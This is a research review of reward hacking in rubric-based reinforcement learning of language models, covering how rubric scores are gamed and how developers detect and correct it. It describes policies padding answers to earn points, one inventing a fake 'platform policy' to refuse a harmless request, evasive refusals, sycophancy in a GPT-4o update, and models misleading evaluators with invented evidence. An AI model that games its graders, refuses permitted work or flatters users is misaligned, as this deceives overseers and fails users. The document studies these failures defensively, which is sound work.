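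The comparison is uneven. The extra criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' test, as the researchers acknowledge, so its effect may overstate what an ordinary addition to a rubric would achieve. It was also weighted very heavily, at between a sixth and a third of the new total, on checklists that typically had about 30 criteria. Its weight equalled the checklist's original total divided by the number of groups.

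The criterion also mostly penalised padding. The training grader marked it unmet for 54 per cent of the untrained model's answers. That figure rose to 82 per cent when the researchers padded the answers with terms from the rubric, but only to 57 per cent when they instead deleted each answer's key sentence.

The gain from overall scoring can't be attributed to aggregation alone either, because the grader can also penalise unlisted faults such as the needless test. Grouped scoring isolates aggregation better, since the grader still judges only the listed criteria. It recovered 8.9 points, just under a third of the loss. On this evidence, aggregation is one cause of the decline in medicine, but it hasn't been shown to be the main one.

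Another result suggests that the prompts and rubrics are not the whole problem. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers from RubricHub, each chosen as the best of six by its rubric score. Appropriateness rose from the untrained model's 54.1 to 66.3, and coverage also rose. Choosing the best of six answers applies far less pressure than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, so a rubric can be a fair guide for mild selection and still fail as a training reward. But the result is only weak evidence about aggregation, because the model was copying answers instead of searching for ways to earn points.

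### A weaker effect in science

Changing the aggregation helped much less in science. On the general criteria used to compare domains, separate scoring had lowered the science policy's score by about 11 points. Grouping recovered 2.6 points in the one reported run. Overall scoring recovered 3.2, 1.8 and 0.5 points in three runs, and only the first gain was clearly distinguishable from zero.

In dialogue, by contrast, grouping recovered all 7.4 lost points in one run, and overall scoring recovered 5 to 6 points in each of three runs. Writing improved even with separate scoring, and overall scoring raised it by another 7.6 points in one run.

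The researchers suggest that demanding science criteria are too hard for the grader to judge together. Science checklists were short, so the difficulty would have to come from the criteria themselves. A simpler possibility is that compensation did less damage in science to begin with. The policy's science responses became less appropriate mainly because they included unrequested material, and grouping the existing criteria does not add a criterion that forbids this.

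The study's full method, ProRubric, did better in science, gaining 7.5 points on average. It rewrites each group of criteria as a short description and adds a condition under which an answer fails the group. Those conditions can penalise faults that the original list left out, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing how the criteria are aggregated and how much came from covering omissions. Rewriting the criteria one by one, without grouping them, gained only about 2 points.

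### Giving a holistic judge a rubric

For overall scoring in the medical experiment, the grader read a detailed checklist before giving a holistic score. No grader saw only a broad principle, so the experiment cannot show how a purely holistic judge would have compared. Liu and colleagues came closer to that comparison by training policies with a judge that followed only general rules, such as being helpful, accurate and harmless, and with a similar judge that also had a rubric for each request.

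The reference judge wrote the rubrics from the user's request and the general rules. The training judge was Qwen3-14B, the largest of the judges that scored without reasoning. The table shows its agreement with the reference judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Qwen3-14B as judge | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.73 | 60.90 |
| After fine-tuning on the reference judge's scores | 87.82 | 89.72 |

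The rubrics helped the original model a great deal. After fine-tuning, they added less than two points, presumably because the model had already learned most of their content from thousands of scores. The fine-tuned judge with rubrics reached 89.72 in agreement with the reference judge, slightly higher than the 8B reasoning judge.

The rubrics still did not prevent reward hacking. The policies earned high scores from the training judge while their scores from the reference judge fell, much as they had without rubrics. The reference judge wrote the rubrics, so a conflict between its standards and the written criteria is unlikely to explain the failure. More likely, the training judge again agreed closely with the reference judge on ordinary answers but not on the unusual ones that training produced. The training judge gave its score immediately and was not required to check the answer against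 each line of the rubric.

This result is a reason for caution about overall scoring in medicine. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps in their main experiments, long enough for policies to find tricks that were rare at the start. The medical runs lasted only 300 steps, so an advantage seen there might not last with longer training. Liu and colleagues also did not have their judge give separate verdicts and add them up, so their results cannot show whether a summed rubric would have failed sooner, later or in a different way.

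### Specific principles against one broad principle

The question of how specific a standard should be predates rubric training. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic compared principles about particular traits with the broad instruction to do what is best for humanity. They studied five traits that seemed worrying when an AI system expressed them: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and insistence on having its own identity.

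Each trait had four principles, such as preferring the reply that showed less desire for power and control. A language model wrote nearly 99,000 questions designed to bring out the traits, and a policy wrote two replies to each. As in Constitutional AI, a feedback model chose between the replies, here using one of the trait's principles, and a preference model learned from its choices.

The cleanest comparison kept the same questions and replies and changed only the principles, so any difference between the two resulting preference models had to come from the principles. The broad standard consisted of nine differently worded principles, and the feedback model used one at random for each choice.

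The researchers tested both models on nine sets of questions, most with one risky and one harmless answer. The model trained on specific principles was slightly better at preferring the harmless answer. The model trained on the broad principle came close on several traits, but on self-identity it chose correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The broad principle seemed to work on these traits only in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.

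The order reversed on tests for more ordinary harm, such as toxic replies or unethical advice. On 500 pairs of replies where four people had agreed on which was less harmful, models trained on the broad principle did better than the model trained on specific ones. One of them, trained on a wider range of questions, also outperformed a preference model trained on human judgments of harm. The specific principles therefore gave finer control over the behaviors they listed, but the broad principle generalized better to other behaviors. Rubrics involve a similar trade-off between controlling what they list and covering what they omit.

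The feedback model compared whole replies under both standards, so the experiment varied how specific the standard was but not the form of the judgment. It compared only the preference models, because the researchers trained no policy on the specific principles.

One of the policies trained on the broad principle learned only from a preference model based on that principle. It performed best after about 250 steps and then became evasive, often starting replies with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". Early in training, when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, it chose immortality and gave reasons. By step 250, it said it could not answer questions about preferences.

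A second policy, trained with a preference model that also learned from human comparisons for helpfulness, avoided this problem. Kundu and colleagues think the missing helpfulness data was the main cause of the evasiveness. The wording of the principles may have contributed, since several of the nine asked which reply was less of a threat or risk to humanity, and a reply that declines to engage poses little risk. A broad principle can thus in effect leave something out. In theory, doing what is best for humanity includes giving useful answers, but the feedback model's choices evidently did not reward usefulness enough.

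Kundu and colleagues worried about leaving questions of value to a model, partly because it interprets the principle according to whatever it absorbed from its training text. They expected that interpretation to vary with culture, language and era. They also warned that a model trained this way might appear reliably harmless and still fail in ways nobody could predict.

### The move towards explicit criteria

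Research since then has largely moved towards explicit criteria. According to Chen and colleagues, training on automatically checkable answers worked so well in mathematics and programming that researchers wanted something similar for open-ended tasks. Rubrics let researchers break a vague aim into points that a model could check. By 2025, separate lines of work on evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety had all begun to write their standards as rubrics.

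Two 2025 studies compared the styles directly. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues reported better results from training with rubrics than with a judge that gave 1-to-10 scores without criteria. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues reached the conclusion in their title, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. Chen and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that checking each part of an instruction separately works consistently better than using a reward model that gives a single score.

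These results do not contradict the medical experiment. They compare grading with written criteria to grading without them, while the graders in the medical experiment all had the same criteria and used them in different ways. Criteria may well help a grader even if adding up separate verdicts is a poor way to use them.

### Judging one style by the other

Both main measures in the medical experiment are rubric scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the physicians' criteria one at a time, and each score was a weighted sum of its verdicts. This might have favoured the policy trained in the same format, but that policy did worst. The advantage of overall scoring is therefore hard to attribute to a test that favoured it.

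Its size depends on which model applies the physicians' criteria.

| Scoring during training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Separate | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Grouped | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Overall | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |

All three models ranked separate scoring last. Overall scoring repaired almost all of the damage by Doubao-lite's scores, but less than 40 per cent by the other two models' scores. Doubao-lite is related to the training grader, so it may share some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy. GPT-5.6-luna ranked grouped scoring slightly ahead of overall scoring, so the order of those two is uncertain.

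Judges that compare answers without a rubric are still not neutral. The researchers told them to consider whether an answer addressed the question, suited the person asking, was accurate and avoided unnecessary length, in that order. They showed the judges each pair in both orders and discarded inconsistent verdicts, which controls for position bias but not for any preference for a particular style.

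The judges disagreed sharply about the policies trained with ProRubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 33 per cent of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80 per cent. Whether the improved training made the medical policy better or worse than the untrained model therefore depends on the judge.

The same judge can reach opposite conclusions in the two styles. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole science answers, it mostly preferred those from the policy trained with separate scoring. When it scored those preferred answers on separate criteria, at most 1 per cent passed the criterion against surplus and repeated material, compared with 35 to 42 per cent of the untrained model's answers. In the whole-answer comparison, the judge apparently decided that greater completeness outweighed the extra length. A holistic judge can thus let one quality make up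 for another, much as a weighted sum does, but without written weights that show by how much.

Instructions to human raters can have a similar effect. Kundu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare replies for harmlessness and told them to mark down evasive replies when both were harmless. In these comparisons, the evasive policy scored worse as training continued. But a separate model, trained to predict how harmful people would find a conversation, rated the same policy the least harmful of the three in the study.

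## Which failures people can detect

When judges disagree this sharply about a policy, developers know that something may be wrong, but not what it is or when it started. Detecting a failure therefore involves three tasks. *Noticing* means realising that a policy's answers have got worse or changed suspiciously. *Locating* means identifying the fault, such as a criterion that the grader credits wrongly or a phrase that earns points without improving the answer. *Dating* means finding the training step at which the gaming began, so that developers can return to an earlier version of the policy. A parent who received 10,890 characters about a baby's fever would notice a problem at once, but couldn't say what in the scoring had caused it.

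False credit seems to be the easiest failure for people to locate, and crude exploitation of a lenient judge seems to be the easiest to notice. Omissions and mild stylistic biases seem to be the hardest to detect. No published study appears to have had people audit both kinds of gaming, so this order is inferred from separate experiments, several of which tested how well models, not people, detect gaming.

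### Checking a rubric grader's verdicts

Mahmoud and colleagues describe rubrics as more interpretable than a single overall score, and this holds up well for false credit. Their graders had to explain each verdict in writing. Someone who doubts that a reply told the parent when the baby needs urgent care can find that verdict, read the grader's reason and look for the danger signs in the reply. If the reply says only "see a doctor if you are worried", a reader with little medical knowledge can see the mistake.

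People can read only a sample of the grader's verdicts because there are so many. One medical run in the Scale AI experiment involved roughly 26 million, from 12,519 prompts, 16 answers to each, about 26 criteria per prompt and five passes through the data. But a small sample is enough to notice a common fault. If a tenth of the credits are false, 200 credits picked at random will include about 20 false ones. Sampling only the credits that are new since the last check, as the exploitation rate does, focuses the checking on what the policy is currently learning.

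Compensation takes even less reading to detect. A short program can list every answer that scored above its group's average while failing the most heavily weighted criterion. In the fever example, it would find the reply that earned 6 of 9 points without mentioning the danger signs. Developers can run the same search on every training step, which also shows when the problem began. The search fails if the rubric lacks the important criterion or the grader has marked it wrongly. It is also impossible with overall scoring, which produces no separate verdict on each criterion.

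### How far people and model graders agree

Experts sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, which limits how confidently anyone can call a verdict false. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with about 3,200 expert verdicts in medicine and a similar number in science. The scores below are macro-F1, out of 100, which averages a model's accuracy on the criteria that experts passed and on those they failed, counting both missed cases and false alarms.

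| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Rejection by the whole panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agrees with experts about as much as experts agree with one another, but the strong training grader does nearly as well. So this test gives little reason to trust the panel over that grader when the two disagree.

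The weak grader's agreement with expert verdicts was only 4 to 6 points lower than the strong one's, yet in training it gave about seven times as much false credit. The experts had judged ordinary answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and agreement on those was again a poor guide to what would happen in training. To detect the false credit, people have to check the grader's verdicts on the policy's latest answers.

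Models can also agree with each other but disagree with people. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts and uses two models to judge whether an agent cheated. The judges agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs. People then labelled 31 of the harder cases. The judges agreed on 23 of these, and their verdict matched the human label in 18. The researchers chose these cases for their difficulty, so the figure understates the judges' usual accuracy, but developers most need a second opinion on hard cases.

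### What a rubric leaves out

A criterion missing from a rubric produces no false verdict. If the fever rubric has no criterion against wrong doses, a grader can judge a reply with a dangerous dose correctly on every criterion, and someone who audits those verdicts will find no errors. The auditor has to read the reply itself and know enough medicine to see that the dose is wrong.

Some effects of omission are obvious, such as the near tripling in length of the medical policy's answers, but the loss of accuracy is much harder to see. The judges' rating for factual correctness fell by less than a point, on a scale where 5 meant one or two minor errors and 3 meant three or four incorrect claims. That corresponds to roughly one more false claim in each answer, among several thousand characters of mostly plausible advice. A parent would be unlikely to find the false claim, and a doctor might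 need several minutes to find it.

Developers can notice an omission more easily by having the same judges compare answers with and without the rubric. A reversal as large as the one in the Scale AI experiment suggests that the rubric lacks something important, but it doesn't show what is missing. The researchers could narrow it down to accuracy, relevance and conciseness because they had already chosen to collect ratings of those qualities. The same method would not identify a quality that nobody had thought of.

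People can also read the rubric before training starts, but it is easier to see what a list contains than what it leaves out. Even a bad criterion can look sound. One in *ImpossibleRubrics* rewarded "0.0%" for ivermectin, which seems precise to a reader who doesn't know that there were no trials behind the figure. The claim that rubrics are easier to audit is therefore true of their verdicts but much weaker for their coverage.

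### Gaming that a reader sees and a judge misses

A holistic judge's single score gives an auditor much less to check, but in the most extreme case on record, people could see the failures that the judges missed. One prompt in that experiment, by Liu and colleagues, asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy refused and praised its own refusal, as it had learned to do. It cited a "platform policy" that supposedly banned 350-word texts and questions about habits.

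A reader needs no expertise to see what is wrong with this answer. The request is harmless, and the ban matches it too closely to be real. The same approach appeared in every answer the researchers inspected, so a reader would probably have noticed it after two or three. The reference judge failed to detect it even with instructions written to catch it.

People might have suspected a problem from the steep late rise in the reference judge's scores, though not from the high scores that both judges gave. Such a large, sudden improvement in a small model late in training is worth investigating, and its timing suggests roughly when the trick began to spread.

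Gaming is harder to catch while it is still rare. If a fifth of the answers contain a trick, a random sample of 14 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. If only one answer in a hundred contains it, the sample needs about 300 answers for the same chance. In both cases, the reader still has to recognise the trick.

Models can help people check answers for gaming. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether each of 5,021 answers and task records was an example of reward hacking. Four correctly classified 91 to 95 per cent of the cases involving style, such as a recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives because positive words earned points. A model asked to look for gaming may detect it better than one asked to score quality, although the benchmark did not include the invented refusals.

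These results come from a collection in which gamed and honest answers were about equally common. Qwen 3.5 Flash, one of the best detectors, wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of honest answers. Early in a training run, when perhaps 10 answers in 1,000 are gamed, that rate would produce about 35 false alarms and at most 10 correct flags. People would have to check the flagged answers, which is still far less work than reading all 1,000.

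Gaming that looks strange also seems easier to detect from a model's internal activity. *U-Space* (2026) used this activity to build a measure that separates gamed answers from honest ones. It used 100 pairs covering 33 methods of cheating, including fabricated citations and sentences addressed to the judge. The paper reports that the measure cannot detect cheats that "do not look strange".

### Biases that readers may share

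Many stylistic biases produce answers that look normal. A reply to the parent that uses bullet points and ends with a kind word may be a good reply, and people like structured answers nearly as much as judging models do. Adding human raters will not expose a bias they share with the judging models, and may reinforce it if their preferences are used in further training.

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented example of people approving a flattering model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Before the launch, automated evaluations of its behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

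Some expert testers said that the behaviour of OpenAI's updated model felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery during the hands-on tests, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI also had no launch evaluation that measured flattery. It released the update because users had responded positively, a decision it later called wrong.

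The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, but users had already received the flattering answers. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The testers had noticed a change but had not identified what it was, and the measurements had not shown it.

The episode is only an analogy for gaming a holistic judge. OpenAI trained the model on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The account therefore gives no evidence that a model judge caused the flattery. It does suggest that a vague objection from an experienced tester can be worth pursuing even when the scores look good.

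Ordinary differences in grading can also hide a mild bias. Two CHERRL researchers scored answers from 24 training steps using the same rubrics as their ordinary judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is small compared with the 0.5 bonus they added for a chosen feature, but a natural bias worth 0.05 would be difficult to find in a sample of this size.

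### People misled by a trained model

Training a model might also make people worse at spotting its errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, given the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers compared how people judged each model before and after reinforcement learning.

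| Task and training reward | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, preference model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general preference model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

After training, the models' answers were little or no more accurate, but people approved them more often. In the first reading experiment, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. In programming, its code was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for.

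The programming task resembles the problem of omission. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to pass those but still failed harder ones. People who checked for much the same things as the training reward missed much the same faults. Someone who audits an answer using only the grader's rubric is similarly likely to miss faults that the rubric omits.

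*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reviewed the original study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. After correcting one of the three experiments, the reviewers found no evidence for the original claim. The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading.

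Its figures from before reinforcement learning are still useful, because bugs in that training cannot explain them. Even before that training, evaluators with the passage in front of them got more than 40 per cent of the reading questions wrong. They had a time limit, and people with more time would presumably do better, but anyone auditing thousands of answers is also short of time.

### Recognising a known trick

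Wang and colleagues ran a more recent test with people, using answers from four of their CHERRL runs. From each run, they took ten answers from before gaming began, ten from around when it began and ten from afterwards, then shuffled all 120. Five of the researchers rated the rewarded feature in each answer as absent, emerging or dominant, without seeing the training step, the score or one another's ratings.

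All five raters gave the same rating to 85 of the 120 answers, and at least four agreed on 101. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only one answer received both "absent" and "dominant" ratings.

This is good evidence that people can consistently recognise a stylistic trick once someone has described it. The raters had a definition of the feature and had practised on examples. They also co-wrote the study, so they knew far more about these tricks than an ordinary reader. The audit did not test whether people could discover a trick that no one had pointed out, which is the harder part of locating it.

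### Finding when the gaming began

People often can't tell from a single answer that stylistic gaming has begun. In one health run, the policy learned to end its answers with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more. One such ending is ordinary politeness, and it becomes suspicious only as it becomes more common. The share of high-scoring answers with this ending reached 20 per cent at step 93, 40 per cent at step 103 and 60 per cent at step 111. Someone who read answers only from steps 50 and 150 would probably notice the change but could not tell when it happened.

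Wang and colleagues built an agent to search training logs for such changes. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the bonus the researchers had added. It could compare answers from different steps, count phrases and write its own analysis code. The table shows the best version's results on the six runs that ended in gaming. The range runs from the earliest to the latest onset under the researchers' different thresholds.

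| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Main fault the agent named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Padding with remarks about the answer |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Growing length, with "feel free" as evidence |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | Wordiness and repetition of "empower" |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | A fixed format |
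| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Self-praise |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | Remarks about the answer itself |

The agent's estimates were off by 120 steps in total, and 82 of those came from the three-part format, whose onset is uncertain because it spread so gradually. The agent cost about five cents per run. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six runs entirely, and showing it the scores did not help.

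The agent was better at estimating when the gaming began than at identifying which feature was being gamed. In the tone run, its estimate was only seven steps late, but it blamed padding instead of the warm closing phrases that earned the bonus. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might penalise the wrong feature. Every test run involved gaming of one fairly visible feature, so the tests do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it could find a subtler bias.

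People can do the same search by hand. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a suspicious feature, counting it at widely spaced steps, finding where it rises and then reading closely around that point. In an early trial, another model compared little more than the first and last steps. It correctly reported gaming but dated the onset to step 631 instead of step 116.

For false credit, the exploitation rate can date the problem, but it requires three leading models to check the policy's answers at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then measured how likely the policy was to write those same answers with the rubric and without it:

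$$\Delta_t = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of an answer. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with access to the rubric. A gap of −0.1 means that each token is typically about 10 per cent less likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap rises towards zero. If the gap stops rising, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, even if the training reward is still going up.

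In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both rise during training will correlate somewhat anyway, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. With the weak grader, the gap levelled off or reversed partway through training, which would have given developers a reason to stop.

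The gap doesn't show which criteria the grader is crediting wrongly. It also can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. Developers who used the gap to decide when to stop would have kept training.

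## How each failure is corrected

Once developers know what the policy is exploiting, they have to change the score so that the exploit stops earning points. Their options differ in whether they can make the change in one place or must repeat it for every prompt, how much it costs, whether it penalises good answers, and whether the policy learns a way around it as training continues. The last of these is the least well tested, because many experiments stop after a few hundred steps. The invented refusals that Liu and colleagues found took 700 to 1,000 steps to raise the reference judge's scores steeply.

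Stronger graders reduce false credit and grouped criteria reduce compensation, but neither adds a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Many fixes therefore change the rubric's text.

### Adding criteria against known tricks

The simplest correction is to add criteria to the rubric that penalise known failures. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that RIFL, a training method from the paper *AdvancedIF*, adds a fixed set of these negative criteria. Someone has to write them, but the same set can serve every prompt.

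In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how long two general anti-gaming criteria kept working. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 9,000 everyday requests and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. Qwen's win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell with the original rubrics, but started to fall only after about step 220 when the two criteria were added. The writer of a fixed criterion can name only the tricks they already know, so this delay is about what one would expect.

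A general criterion can also penalise good answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the extra criterion for a direct, relevant answer recovered about eight points of appropriateness. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the training grader's "unmet" verdicts on the untrained model's answers, it found 52 per cent of them unwarranted. Such a harsh criterion can still help training, because a penalty that falls on every answer in a group cancels out. The criterion also detected a real fault, since the grader marked it unmet for 81 per cent of answers to which the researchers had added a mildly inappropriate recommendation, compared with 56 per cent of reworded answers.

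### Failure clauses

The policy can offset an ordinary penalty by scoring points elsewhere. A *failure clause* prevents this within a group of criteria by cancelling all of the group's points when a named fault occurs. In the grouped fever rubric, the first group (the danger signs and the baby's age) is worth 5 points, and the second (the four minor tips) is worth 4. To discourage replies that bury the danger signs, the developers can either deduct 2 points or add a failure clause to the first group.

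| Reply to the parent | Two-point penalty | Failure clause |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the danger signs, asks the age, gives no tips | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Meets every criterion but buries the danger signs | 7/9 | 4/9 |

With the penalty, the second reply still wins, because its four tips outweigh the deduction. With the clause, it loses.

ProRubric, the full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ends each group's description with such a clause, for example that the answer delays urgent care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the descriptions before training, and the grader then gives one verdict per group.

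With the 4B model, ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 under separate scoring to 36.8, and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Its policy answered "My baby has a fever" in about 5,300 characters and met both of the physicians' criteria. Most of the gain came from grouping. When the researchers removed the failure clauses, appropriateness fell by an average of 2.3 points across three runs, with drops ranging from 0.9 to 4.0. They deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording, so some failure conditions probably remained, and the clauses may contribute more than this drop suggests.

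The clauses' effect is clearer on faults that no criterion mentions. Adding a needless, high-risk test to an answer lowered its score by 5.8 points under ProRubric and by 1.4 under grouping alone. However, a person or model still has to identify the fault beforehand. A clause also voids only its own group, so extra material elsewhere still earns points. ProRubric's medical answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The method also did slightly worse than separate scoring on ResearchQA (61.1 against 62.9), a research-question test that rewards broad coverage.

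### Attacking a rubric before training

Qin and colleagues attacked rubrics to measure their weaknesses, while *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to repair them. In its method, RubricArmor, a model writes a bad answer meant to meet every criterion. A separate grader checks that the answer earns full marks, and a quality judge confirms that it has a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria remain intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

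In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city's name. An answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check for that error.

To measure the improvement, the researchers used the rubrics to choose the better of two answers on nine test sets. On average, the choice was correct 70.1 per cent of the time with rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt, 74.0 per cent with those from the strongest rival method, and 77.1 per cent with RubricArmor's. On one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the repairs mostly replaced existing criteria or made them more precise.

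Checking the attacks made a large difference. In one variant, the model described possible defects but did not write a bad answer that the grader and judge could test. Overall accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent. On difficult chat questions, accuracy was 69.1 per cent, lower than the 74.7 per cent for the unrepaired rubrics. The researchers suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalise valid answers.

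RubricArmor requires each criterion to test one requirement. This should reduce the most common kind of false credit, in which a grader passes a compound criterion that the answer only partly meets. But splitting a criterion also lets an answer earn points for meeting part of it, which makes compensation easier. RubricArmor doesn't counter this, because it gives every criterion equal weight and adds up the verdicts.

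The researchers also trained three small models on 2,000 requests with rubrics from RubricArmor and four other methods. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The comparisons used final scores on general benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence of less gaming.

Repairing rubrics this way takes many model calls per prompt, but developers only have to do it once. A harder problem is that the main experiments used one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so any defect it cannot recognise stays in the rubric. A few rounds of attack are also a much weaker test than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes many answers to every prompt and learns to repeat whatever scores best.

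### Changing the rubric during training

Developers can also wait for the policy's answers to reveal the weakness. Online Rubrics Elicitation, a method from 2025, compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy and draws new criteria from the differences. According to Li and colleagues, such comparisons may pick up incidental differences instead of real gaps in quality. Their method, CARE, compares the policy's answers with a model answer.

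Before training, GPT-4.1 wrote an answer to each prompt using the rubric. Li and colleagues kept only the prompts whose answers two other models both accepted. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer in the group with GPT-4.1's answer. If the policy's answer met a criterion only by gaming it, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a ban on the trick. If the judge finds no gaming, it turns the most important difference in quality into a new or sharper criterion.

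Breaking a ban costs the answer its whole score:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \times \prod_b s_b$$

Here *R* is the ordinary rubric score, and $s_b$ is 1 if the answer respects ban *b* and 0 otherwise. This veto voids the whole score rather than one group of criteria, as a failure clause does, so points earned elsewhere cannot compensate for breaking a ban.

In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the policy returned Python code because the rubric required only "a script". The judge compared this with the model answer and added a ban on programming scripts. In another case, the rubric asked for detailed examples and studies on how music affects plants, but the policy wrote a general discussion. The revised criterion required at least two named studies or experiments. The first revision fixes the problem, but the second could create a new one, since a small model might invent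 two studies and a grader without access to the literature might accept them.

The table shows results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no previous training in following instructions. In Arena-Hard, a judge compares the model's answers with those of a baseline model. InfoBench tests how well the model follows detailed instructions.

| Rubric during training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | Win rate against GPT-4.1 over 300 steps |
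|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.0 | 81.2 | Peaked near step 100, then fell |
| Fixed, with two general anti-gaming criteria | 2.4 | 82.0 | Fell after about step 220 |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | 3.2 | 79.0 | Did not keep rising |
| CARE, repairs only | 5.3 | 82.9 | Levelled off |
| CARE, new quality criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 | Peaked near step 200, then fell |
| CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | Kept rising, to 47% |

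Both parts of CARE seem necessary. Without repairs, the policy improved quickly and then declined. With repairs alone, it did not decline but remained at a lower level. When an ordinary averaged criterion replaced the veto in the repairs-only version, the Arena-Hard score fell from 5.3 to 3.4, as one would expect if the policy made up for broken bans with points on other criteria.

A veto depends on the judge identifying gaming correctly, and a bad repair can do more harm than leaving the rubric alone. When the judge had a model answer to compare against, people agreed with 99 per cent of its decisions about gaming. Without one, they agreed with 67 per cent, and the trained policy scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 it reached with an unrepaired rubric.

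CARE requires a trustworthy model answer for every prompt and extra judging at every step. It also makes training harder to monitor, because the criteria keep changing and developers can no longer compare the reward at step 250 with the reward at step 50. Corrections are slow because a revised rubric takes effect only when its prompt comes up again, and the policy takes about 94 steps to go through all the prompts. Li and colleagues report that the late improvement also appeared when they repeated training with three random seeds, but 300 steps is well short of the point at which the invented refusals began to raise scores.

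### Dropping criteria at random

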